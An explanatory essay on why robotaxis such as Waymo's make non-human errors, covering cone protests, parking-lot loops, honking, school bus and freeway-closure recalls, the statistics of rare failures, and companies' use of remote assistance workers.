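A robotaxi can detect everything around it correctly and still fail to reach its destination. In the summer of 2023, an anonymous anti-car group called Safe Street Rebel stopped dozens of robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The group wanted to draw attention to an upcoming vote by California's utilities commission on letting Cruise and Waymo expand in the city.

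SFist (2023), a San Francisco news site, was sceptical at first because the clips in the group's video were only two or three seconds long. But other reporters soon described the trick working. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how a car's side lights started flashing orange as soon as the cone was in place, and the car stayed where it was. Mission Local followed the group one night as it stopped a Waymo and a Cruise on Steiner Street.

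### Why a cone stopped the cars

Neither company explained the effect. Waymo said the protesters misunderstood how its vehicles work, but it did not deny that the cones stopped the cars. The protesters guessed that the cone partly blocked the lidar on the roof, according to *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* by the security expert Schneier.

That is plausible, because a small object close to a sensor hides a large area further away. To use invented figures, a cone 30 centimetres wide and 1.5 metres in front of a sensor would hide a strip four metres wide at a distance of 20 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. Other sensors may cover some of the gap, but losing part of the forward view is still a good reason for a car to begin a fallback maneuver, and the flashing lights are consistent with that explanation.

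The planner may also have treated the cone as an obstacle. A car can usually wait for an obstacle to move, as with a pedestrian crossing, or steer around it, as with a parked van. But a cone on the hood stays directly in front of the car whichever way it steers, so every forward path appears blocked. If the planner can only wait or go around, it has no way to proceed.

Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that developers make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. Wan had studied open-source driving software, not Cruise's or Waymo's. *Too Afraid to Drive*, a 2022 study of such software, describes how a system called Apollo handles stop signs. Apollo lists the vehicles that arrived first and waits for them to leave, but the list could include a stationary bicycle. If only one vehicle or bicycle remains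 on the list, a timeout eventually lets the car go, without determining whether the bicycle is waiting its turn. A timeout would be a poor solution for a cone on the hood, because the cone would block just as much of the view after five minutes as it did at the start.

A human driver would not set off with a cone on the hood either, so stopping does not count as a non-human error. The driver would just get out and remove it. A robotaxi has no way to remove the cone, even if its software recognizes the prank, and if it drove on, the cone might fall into the path of a cyclist. The cars had to wait for a technician to reset them, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, although Mission Local reports that company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes. The protests are therefore weak evidence of missing commonsense.

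### Eight laps of a parking lot

On December 9, 2024, Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, was taking a Waymo to the airport in Phoenix when it began to circle a parking lot. It went around eight times, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles*. Johns filmed the ride and asked a customer service agent whether somebody was playing a joke. The delay lasted just over five minutes, and Johns caught his flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025) initially reported that he had missed it, but was later corrected.

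Waymo did not charge for the ride and said a software update had since resolved the problem, but it did not give a cause. Gizmodo's *LA Man Says He Almost Missed His Flight After Waymo Drove Him* notes that what went wrong was still unclear a month later.

Other Waymos have driven in loops too. Hill (2024), in *Waymo robotaxi gets stuck endlessly circling roundabout*, describes an empty car that went around 37 times by some accounts. Waymo also addressed that problem with a software update. Ettinger's *Waymo autonomous taxi gets trapped in a parking lot* describes a Waymo in Venice, California, that drove into a post office parking lot whose exit gate was locked and circled the lot five times until a human driver sent by Waymo took over.

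The locked gate suggests how such a loop can arise. One part of the software might use the map to pick the quickest route out of the lot, while another part stops the car before it hits the gate. If the first part has no record of this stop, it will send the car around the lot to try the same gate again.

The same thing can happen to any system that chooses its next action only from its present situation. If everything the software takes into account is the same after a lap, it chooses the same action and the car repeats the lap. Traffic and the time of day will have changed slightly, but these changes may not affect the choice of route. The loop ends only if something outside changes, such as the gate opening, or if the software also takes into account a record of the previous lap.

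The textbook planner's penalty for delay doesn't solve this, because it counts only the seconds still to come. Ignoring lost time is usually sensible, since no decision can recover it, but lost time is also evidence that the planner's estimates are wrong. In an invented example, the planner estimates 40 seconds for the near exit and 100 for the far one, so it is right to try the near exit first. But if it makes the same estimates after every failure, the car will have spent 320 seconds on eight laps trying to save 60.

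Johns needed much less evidence to suspect a problem. According to ABC Action News, Johns told CNN about wondering what was going on by the second loop and feeling like the victim of a prank. A human driver might pass the same exit twice in an unfamiliar parking lot, but an attentive one taking a passenger to the airport would almost never make eight laps, so the loop counts as a non-human error, unlike the stop for the cone.

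CW Omaha reports that the agent told Johns about having "received notification" of a possible routing issue, but had no option to control the car. So Waymo had some way of detecting the problem, but detecting it did not lead the car to choose another route.

Correcting the route remotely may not be enough either. A reporter for Fortune (2023) was riding in a Cruise robotaxi when it headed away from the destination. A call center worker said the company had redirected the car, and it turned back toward the destination but then went the wrong way again. The new instruction had evidently not fixed whatever caused the first detour.

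### Horns at four in the morning

In the summer of 2024, Waymo's cars kept people awake by honking at one another in a San Francisco parking lot, where the cars waited and recharged between rides. The honking began on July 28, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. It happened when cars returned in the early hours of the morning and the lot became congested.

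Waymo had added the horn feature to prevent slow collisions, including ones that would not be its cars' fault. If a driver backs out of a parking space without seeing the Waymo behind, a honk may well prevent a dent. According to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*, the feature set off chain reactions in a lot full of Waymos. A car that backs out of one neighbour's way will often move toward another.

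The repair took about three weeks. Waymo changed the software at least twice, and the honking stopped for a while and then returned. On August 19 Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, apologised on a livestream that resident Sophia Tung had set up to film the lot. He said the cars no longer honked at each other, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*. *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (Pena, 2024) reports that Waymo also said it would love to have a feature that identifies its other vehicles.

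The honking differs from the parking lot loop because the feature may have been achieving its goal of avoiding collisions. If the cars did not collide, a program that checked for progress toward that goal would have found nothing wrong. The software lacked the knowledge that a horn is a message to a driver and that these cars had no drivers. It also gave too little weight, or none, to the people asleep next door.

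Waymo could have stopped the noise with a rule against honking in its own lots. Teaching its cars to recognise other Waymos would be a more general fix, but it would not help with another company's empty robotaxi. A person would apply the same idea to both cases without a new rule.

### Empty cars on a dead-end street

In spring 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta's Buckhead district, complained that empty Waymos kept driving in, turning around and leaving. They had first seen the cars about two months earlier, and large groups had been coming for a couple of weeks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026). One resident thought 50 had come through between six and seven one morning. Another put a child-shaped warning sign in the road, which caused a traffic jam of Waymos trying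 to turn around, according to Bernabe's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026).

Waymo said it had worked with its fleet partner to "address this routing behavior". It told FOX 5 Atlanta that idle cars wait in busy areas so they can respond quickly to demand (*Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*). It did not explain why the cars had gone to Battleview Drive. Residents said they had contacted the company but got no reply.

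The reports do not establish whether the same cars kept returning or different cars each came once. If each came once, no car was in a loop. Turning around in a cul-de-sac takes about a minute, and a program that monitored a single car's journey would be unlikely to flag it. The absurdity would be apparent only to someone watching the street, or detectable by a program that counted visits across the whole fleet and included a limit on how many a quiet street should have to tolerate.

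The traffic may also have served a purpose for Waymo, since idle cars have to be somewhere and a car near likely customers can reach them sooner. But the problem was foreseeable, because dozens of robotaxis had already clogged a cul-de-sac by August 2023, in an incident that KQED mentions. A month after the Atlanta complaints, people in the Westchester neighbourhood of Los Angeles said that Waymos were parking on their streets at all hours, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). Those cars were parked rather than circling, so the Atlanta routing fix may not have affected them.

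### What a progress monitor would need

The simplest monitor looks for repetition. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that operate phones, describes a detector that records each screen and the action the agent took there. If the same pair recurs, the detector adds a warning to the agent's input. If the detector triggers again before the agent reaches a new screen, the software marks the current subgoal as failed and must make a new plan.

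A similar detector in a car could record the car's position, direction and destination. It would have caught the parking lot loop on the second lap without understanding parking lots, but it would also raise an alarm when a car circled the block for a good reason, such as waiting for a passenger to come out. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies the failures of AI agents, defines a loop as repetition "without advancing the task", so a monitor has to represent the task to apply that definition.

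For a taxi, one measure of advance is the estimated time left. On a smooth journey it falls by about one second every second. If it is the same at the end of a lap as at the start, the lap has achieved nothing. In a traffic jam, however, the estimate may also stop falling, and the best plan may be to sit there. A useful monitor would therefore need to represent at least:

- the goal, separately from the route the car is currently following
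- how much progress it should have made by now
- what it has already tried, and how that turned out
- why it is not advancing, and whether waiting is likely to help.

Robotics researchers have built monitors with some of these abilities. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes Sentinel, a system with two detectors. One looks for erratic changes in a robot's planned actions, and the other uses a vision-language model to find cases where consistent actions fail to achieve the goal. The first would probably have missed the circling Waymo's problem because its laps were consistent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that slow progress and stalling can look alike on video, so the monitor receives a description of the task, a time limit and the time elapsed.

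Noticing a stall only helps if the car then revises the assumption that caused it. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for a robot that handles objects, in which a model compares the result of each action with the intended result and forms a hypothesis about the cause before acting again. At the Venice gate, the car needed to drop the assumption that the exit was open. It might then have looked for another exit, or requested a driver after one lap if there was none.

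Such checks need not run in full all the time. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a review of systems that monitor their own reasoning, describes one that starts a resource-intensive investigation only after a less demanding process has found an anomaly. This would suit a car with a fast driving network and a slower vision-language model. The phone system with the loop detector completed all the tasks in its benchmark, so software can evidently recover from dead ends in at least one setting, though mistakes do far less harm on a phone than on a street.

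### Whether harmless errors matter

A writer for The Autopian, a car website, argues that the press made too much of Johns's ride, because five wasted minutes do not deserve the alarm that the Cruise dragging did. That seems right about safety. None of the reported cone stops, loops or honking episodes injured anyone, and Waymo corrected most of them within weeks.

A harmless error can have the same cause as a dangerous one. Like the circling Waymo, the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian kept following its plan as evidence grew that the plan was failing. A monitor that compared the expected result of a maneuver with the actual one might have helped in both cases, although in the Cruise car it would have had to work within a second or two.

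Stopping when unsure, by contrast, is often what the designers intended, and it is hard to think of a better response for a single car with a blocked view. The disruption is greater when many cars become unsure at once, whereas a protester with a cone could stop only one car at a time. Mijares Torres (2025) reports in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymos froze mid-ride across the city during the power cut of December 2025 and disrupted traffic.

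## School buses, closed freeway lanes and whether recalls fix the problem

Waymo ended the honking in San Francisco with a few weeks of software changes. It also updated its software after cars drove past stopped school buses, and again after cars entered closed freeway lanes, but both kinds of incident continued.

### How one good rule may have defeated another

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped.

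In September 2025, Waymo's cars began breaking the second half of that rule. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on before the bus turned off its lights or pulled in its arm. In the first case Waymo knows of, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going.

The cars had evidently detected the buses. Waymo blames features that keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, its software could determine that the car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle and should therefore move.

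San Francisco's firefighters had complained for years about robotaxis that stopped in front of fire engines and stayed there. Waymo does not specify whether fire engines count as priority vehicles. If they do, these features are roughly what the firefighters wanted.

The features had existed for some time without causing this error. It appeared only with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo does not describe the change, but a simplified pair of rules shows how it could have caused the error:

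1. If a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, wait.
2. If a priority vehicle is trying to move and this car is in its way, move.

The second rule depends on a prediction. Suppose, with invented figures, that passing the bus carries a penalty of 50, and blocking a priority vehicle carries a penalty of 80 times the probability that the vehicle is trying to move. If the old prediction method put that probability at 0.1 for a loading bus, the penalty for waiting was 8, so the car waited. If the new method put it at 0.7, the penalty for waiting was 56, so the car passed the bus even though neither rule had changed.

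A bus driver who has put the stop arm out does not intend to leave yet, so nobody can be holding the bus up. That knowledge would have prevented the error. The software apparently used the lights and the arm to decide whether to stop, but gave them too little weight when predicting what the bus would do next.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing an increase in the number of cars passing buses. The company installed new software on all the affected cars between November 5 and 17, before filing the recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10. A software recall can be carried out without taking cars to a garage.

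With the update, getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo mentions "other enhancements" around school buses but does not say whether it corrected the prediction. If it did not, a car could still wrongly conclude that it was blocking a loading bus, and only the change in priority would keep it stopped.

### The violations that came after the update

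The federal investigation began with an incident that probably had a different cause. In a video from Atlanta, a Waymo came out on the right side of a stopped school bus, drove across the front of it close to children getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the route. Waymo said the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, the mistake can be explained without a faulty priority rule. A human driver in the same driveway could have inferred from the bus and the children that the lights were on.

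School buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on November 24, 2025, referred to 19 incidents that the school district had documented. Five occurred after November 5, the day Waymo wrote to the district about its software update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district's lawyer wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo stop driving during morning and afternoon school hours. Waymo would not suspend service and said it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

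Those five violations are weaker evidence than the district thought. Waymo only started installing the update on November 5 and took 12 days to finish, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. The district's later count of 23 incidents by January 23, 2026, reported by Education Week (2026), is better evidence. Nineteen came in roughly the first three months of the school year and four in the next two, which suggests that the update helped, although the later period included the winter holidays.

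The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later incidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus.

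Up to that point the car had behaved correctly, and better than several human drivers who passed the same bus. A person made the mistake, and the recall could not have prevented it because the recall dealt with a rule about priority vehicles.

A driverless car may therefore illegally pass a school bus for at least three reasons: it can't see the bus's signals, its software gives the rule the wrong priority, or a remote worker gives it a wrong answer. Parents and police see the same offence in all three cases, but fixing one cause may not fix the others. The recall may therefore have fixed the defect Waymo described even though the violations continued.

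The NTSB has since added an incident from March 25, 2026, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem, and expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

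NHTSA's finding is weaker evidence against the repair than it sounds, because the two periods differ greatly in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas the time since then includes most of a school year. Suppose Waymos passed three buses a week before the update and one a week during the 30 school weeks after it. There would be 27 incidents before and 30 after, so most would have come after the update even though it cut the weekly number by two-thirds.

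To measure the repair's effect, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars meet stopped buses. It asked Waymo for this figure in December 2025, but the answer is not public. Waymo's chief safety officer spoke only of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to TechCrunch's *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior*.

### Thirteen entries into closed freeway lanes

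Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025, according to *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*. Press accounts of what followed differ. For example, CBT News reports eight incidents in Phoenix on April 19, 2026, but Waymo's recall report lists five.

According to that report, published by NHTSA, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place, including better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered construction zones by driving between the cones that separated a closed lane from an open one.

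Waymo blames the Bay Area entries on wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. A planner that weighs factors such as collision risk and delay could easily get the priorities wrong. A closed lane is usually empty, so driving in it carries little risk of collision and no delay. Unless the software adds a large penalty for the closure, it may rate the closed lane as the best on the freeway. A human driver in heavy traffic would find an empty lane suspicious, since other people would be using it if they could.

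The June recall, 26E035, covered 3,871 vehicles. The only improvement listed in the NHTSA version dated June 17 was better performance around construction zones. According to the amended version of July 2, the new software recognizes construction zones better, ranks them more appropriately against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made remote workers better able to help a car that had entered one.

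Slowing down is the most general of these fixes because it reduces the danger to road workers no matter why the car entered the work zone, but it helps only if the car detects that it may be in one.

Waymo began installing the software on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

### The autumn entries and the California ban

According to Rivers, Waymo's next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three cars that week entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

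On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into zones where people were working, and noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action after May 18. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, and on November 19 it filed recall 26E086 for 4,488 vehicles. It reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and has no final remedy yet.

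The effect of the June software is hard to judge from the 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn. The spring entries fell on only three days, and cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so those 13 entries may represent as few as three closures. The autumn incidents were apparently more spread out, which could mean that the cars failed at more places. But Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles by then, and it has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly in either period.

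On November 19 Waymo also filed its recall over officers directing traffic. Unlike with the freeway recall, Waymo had already completed the repair, on November 6, according to Claims Journal.

Going by Rivers's dates, a Waymo with the updated software tried to pass a police rolling roadblock on a California freeway around November 10. The update concerned manual commands at intersections, while here the police were using patrol cars. A person would see in both cases that the police want traffic to stay back. The update didn't carry over to this case, although a single incident can't show how well it works in general.

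### Waymo's recalls so far

| Filed | Defect | Remedy | Known recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Misjudged the path of a towed pickup | New software | None reported |
| June 2024 | Gave a utility pole a low damage score | New software and map edges | None reported |
| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | New software | Hit a barrier arm in July 2025 |
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Changed the ranking of two rules | More violations after the update |
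| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floods on faster roads | Weather limits and map changes; final remedy pending | Drove into floods in Atlanta that month |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software and better closure information | Eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy pending | Too early to tell |
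| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for officers' signals | New software | None reported |

A recurrence here means that the behaviour happened again, whether or not the cause was the same. Judging by public reports, the two oldest repairs have held best, and both concerned a particular object that the software misjudged. The school bus and freeway recalls concerned instructions from people, which can take many forms. This fits the idea that the cars lack general social knowledge, but it isn't strong evidence, because buses and road works are much more common than pickups towed at an angle. Austin's cameras were also recording every school bus violation, while utility poles aren't monitored that way.

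### Why recall counts mislead

Waymo filed one recall in the second half of 2025 and four in 2026. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that its cars are getting worse, because the number of incidents depends on how much the cars drive as well as how often they fail per mile. If a fleet doubles its mileage and cuts its failures per mile by 40%, it will have 20% more incidents.

Waymo's fleet has grown quickly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put it at about 2,000 vehicles in October 2025, and the November 2026 recalls covered 4,488. Adding up the four recalls of 2026 gives a misleadingly high total of 16,638 vehicles, almost four times the size of the fleet, because nearly every car runs the same software and is counted in each recall.

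The number of errors also depends on where the cars drive. Cars can't enter a closed freeway lane until they start using freeways, so the first freeway recall came soon after the first freeway rides. A company that expands into a snowy city or onto a new kind of road will meet hazards its cars have never faced. Its total errors may rise even while its cars improve everywhere they already drive.

Companies also have some choice about what to report as a defect. Waymo filed the school bus and freeway recalls although no collision had occurred. A company that waited until someone was hurt would have fewer recalls, even though its cars would be worse.

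### The arithmetic of a long tail

How much each repair achieves depends on how the incidents are spread across different types of hazard, which even a fair measure of incidents per mile would not show.

Suppose there are 10,000 types and that the type ranked *k* in frequency occurs in proportion to 1/*k*. The second most common type is then half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If engineers completely fix the *m* most common types, the share of incidents they remove is

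share removed = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000)

The denominator is about 9.79. For the ten most common types, the numerator is about 2.93, so fixing them removes about 30% of incidents.

| Types fixed | Share of incidents removed, 1/*k* pattern |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

Each step takes ten times as many repairs as the one before and removes roughly another quarter of the original incidents. After 100 repairs, 47% of the incidents remain. If the fleet has doubled its mileage by then, people will see almost as many incidents as at the start. The remaining incidents will look like freak events, because the most common unfixed type makes up only about 0.2% of them.

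Suppose instead that each type is half as common as the one before it. The first type accounts for half of all incidents, the second for a quarter and the third for an eighth. Fixing the first ten types would leave only (1/2)^10 of incidents, or about 0.1%. A company could then reasonably promise that its strange errors were nearly over.

Nobody outside the companies knows which pattern is closer to the truth. One way to find out would be to sort a large, complete set of incidents from before any repairs by type. A random sample of 1,000 incidents would contain about 500 different types under the 1/*k* pattern, but only about ten under the halving pattern. It would also help to know the number of new types per million miles, measured in the same cities under the same reporting rules. That number should soon fall close to zero under the halving pattern, while new types would keep appearing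 for years under the 1/*k* pattern.

The number of error types depends on how the incidents are sorted. Passing a school bus is one type if sorted by behaviour, but at least three if sorted by cause. Very broad types would make the tail of rare errors look short, while treating every street and every hour as different would make it look endless. It is sensible to count errors as one type when a single repair can remove them all.

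### Whether fixes generalize

The arithmetic assumes that a repair removes one type of incident without affecting the others. A developer would object that repairs to learned software don't have such isolated effects.

When a car drives between cones into a closed lane, engineers can recreate the scene in simulation, vary the spacing of the cones, the traffic, the weather and the number of workers, and train the software on thousands of versions. The driving network uses the same internal connections for many situations, so training on freeway cones may also improve how it handles a street closed for a parade. Engineers can also keep every version as a test for later releases. The whole fleet gets each repair, whereas a lesson learned by a human driver improves only that driver. Waymo updated 3,067 cars within eight weeks of the first known school bus incident.

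Some repairs help in more than the original case. After the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which helps with every kind of object. Waymo reports a low rate of serious crashes across a much larger fleet than it had in 2024. That would be hard to achieve if engineers had to repair every hazard separately.

Even a small spillover would make repairs much more effective. If each of the first 100 repairs also reduced incidents of every type further down the list by 1%, the share of incidents remaining after those repairs would fall from 47% to about 17%. Those 100 repairs would then prevent more incidents than 1,000 would without spillover.

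But a change to shared software can also do harm, as Waymo's new prediction method did at school buses. If each of the 100 repairs instead made the types further down the list 1% more common, the total would rise by 27%. Testing should catch most such side effects, but engineers can only test for situations they have thought of or recorded.

Waymo's recall filings describe the repairs too briefly to show whether they fixed a general problem or only specific errors. The new ranking for school buses seems to be a narrow rule, while the freeway software may have changed something more general. The recurrences are evidence that these repairs did not generalize widely, but the repairs could still have made a smaller improvement across many types of error, which would be very hard to see in a list of incidents.

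A better test would use situations that the engineers had deliberately left out of training. If Waymo trained its software on freeway construction and the cars then got better at handling closures for crashes, parades and fallen trees, that would be good evidence of generalization. California could ask for such results before it lets the cars back on the freeways, since cars that handle Burlingame's cones perfectly might still mishandle the next closure.

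## How often robotaxis ask people for help

Waymo's June 2026 freeway repairs relied partly on remote workers, whose help makes it harder to judge how much commonsense the cars have. If a person helps whenever a car is stuck, the car may make few visible errors even if it has little commonsense. Some critics have therefore used the number of requests for help to measure how much judgment the companies outsource.

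### From a question to an answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven developers of driverless vehicles to ask how their remote assistance works. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Markey's office published that letter with the replies from Waymo, Zoox, Tesla, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro. Most of the seven replies describe much the same procedure.

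According to Waymo's letter, the vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) starts the exchange. It contacts remote assistance when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". The request goes to an available worker who has passed a test for that type of task. Tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to finding a path around an obstacle.

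The worker then looks at the scene through the car's cameras. Zoox's workers can also hear audio from the car's microphones and see the software's planned next move. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request.

Often the worker only has to pick an answer. ABC15 reports that Waymo's software can send workers multiple-choice questions. A Motional worker may approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pickup area. At May Mobility, workers approve driving choices that fall outside the vehicle's "pre-approved driving behavior".

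The automated driving system keeps control and checks a worker's suggestion against what its sensors detect. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo says workers respond in "a matter of seconds" on average. It also says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before a worker answers, as might happen if a double-parked van drove off.

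If the connection fails and no answer comes, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition by itself. For example, an Aurora truck might pull off the freeway. Motional may send staff to a car that nobody can help remotely. In December 2025, slow answers over working connections turned out to be a more serious problem than failed connections.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a live link. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may do this. As a last resort, they can take over a Tesla robotaxi that is moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a worker prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

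Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's assistants are nonetheless drivers "in a very real sense". Whether that is right depends on why one is distinguishing assistants from drivers. Who controls the brakes matters a good deal for safety, because a remote driver with a delayed picture may brake too late. It matters much less for judging whether the car has commonsense, because a worker who decides that a row of cones closes the left lane has supplied the judgment even if the software steers.

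### Cruise's figures in 2023

The first widely reported figures came from Cruise, a month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to five miles (quoted on the Italian mailing list Nexa, 2023). Marcus concluded in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* that if the figures were right, the cars fell far short of what Cruise had led the public to believe.

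A Cruise spokesperson confirmed that its cars opened a remote assistance session every four to five miles, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. But Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, said that the cars often opened a session before it was certain that they needed help, and that many sessions ended before a person had looked at anything. Vogt said that the cars were under remote assistance 2–4% of the time, and he saw little financial benefit in reducing this further, as Teslarati reports. Cruise also said that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The figure of 1.5 workers per car probably covered the whole operations staff.

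Cruise's own numbers are consistent with each other. Twenty cars that each need help 4% of the time would occupy one assistant for 80% of a shift, and 15 cars at 2% would take up 30%. At an assumed average speed of 10 mph, a session every 4.5 miles means one every 27 minutes. If cars were getting help 2–4% of the time, each session would last roughly half a minute to a minute, so the sessions were frequent but short. These numbers don't measure how often a car would have done something wrong without help.

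### What the companies told Markey

Markey's inquiry produced more detail about the workers than about the cars. The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's staff, published in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the worker.

| Company | Location of workers | Delay in milliseconds |
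|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 (US), 250 (Philippines) |
| Zoox | US | Up to 333 |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 to the worker, 80 back |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Nuro | US | 200 |

Markey's report describes the longer delays as dangerous and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* unsafe, but it also says that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. A quarter of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for a yes or a no, and the wait for a free worker can be hundreds of times longer.

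Waymo is the only one of the seven with workers abroad. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed this overseas staff at a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026. According to Futurism, he declined to say how many remote staff the company had. Two weeks later, Waymo said about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which is about one for every 43 cars. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Only workers in the US handle collisions and other complex events. The NTSB describes one case in which a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, and a worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

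All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said it was "not material" to judging the software's performance. May Mobility said the lack of a standard measure would make its numbers misleading.

Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on the share of driving time in which workers help its cars. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 42 million seconds a week, and the fleet drives over four million miles a week, so workers can spend at most about 10.6 seconds helping per mile. At an assumed average of 15 mph, that is 4.4% of driving time. The true share must be lower, because workers are sometimes idle and some deal with dirty cabins or police officers. Waymo's cars very likely need less help than Cruise's did, but the limit is about as high as Vogt's figure for Cruise, so the published numbers aren't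 enough to show it.

Motional came closest to giving a trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by March 2026 only about 6% did. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles. However, the share would also fall if other kinds of request had increased, and cars that are better at steering around obstacles have not necessarily learned to recognize what they are.

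In a letter, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance but did not argue for abolishing it. He allowed that remote assistance workers may be "an important redundancy mechanism".

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymos stopped at intersections across the affected area.

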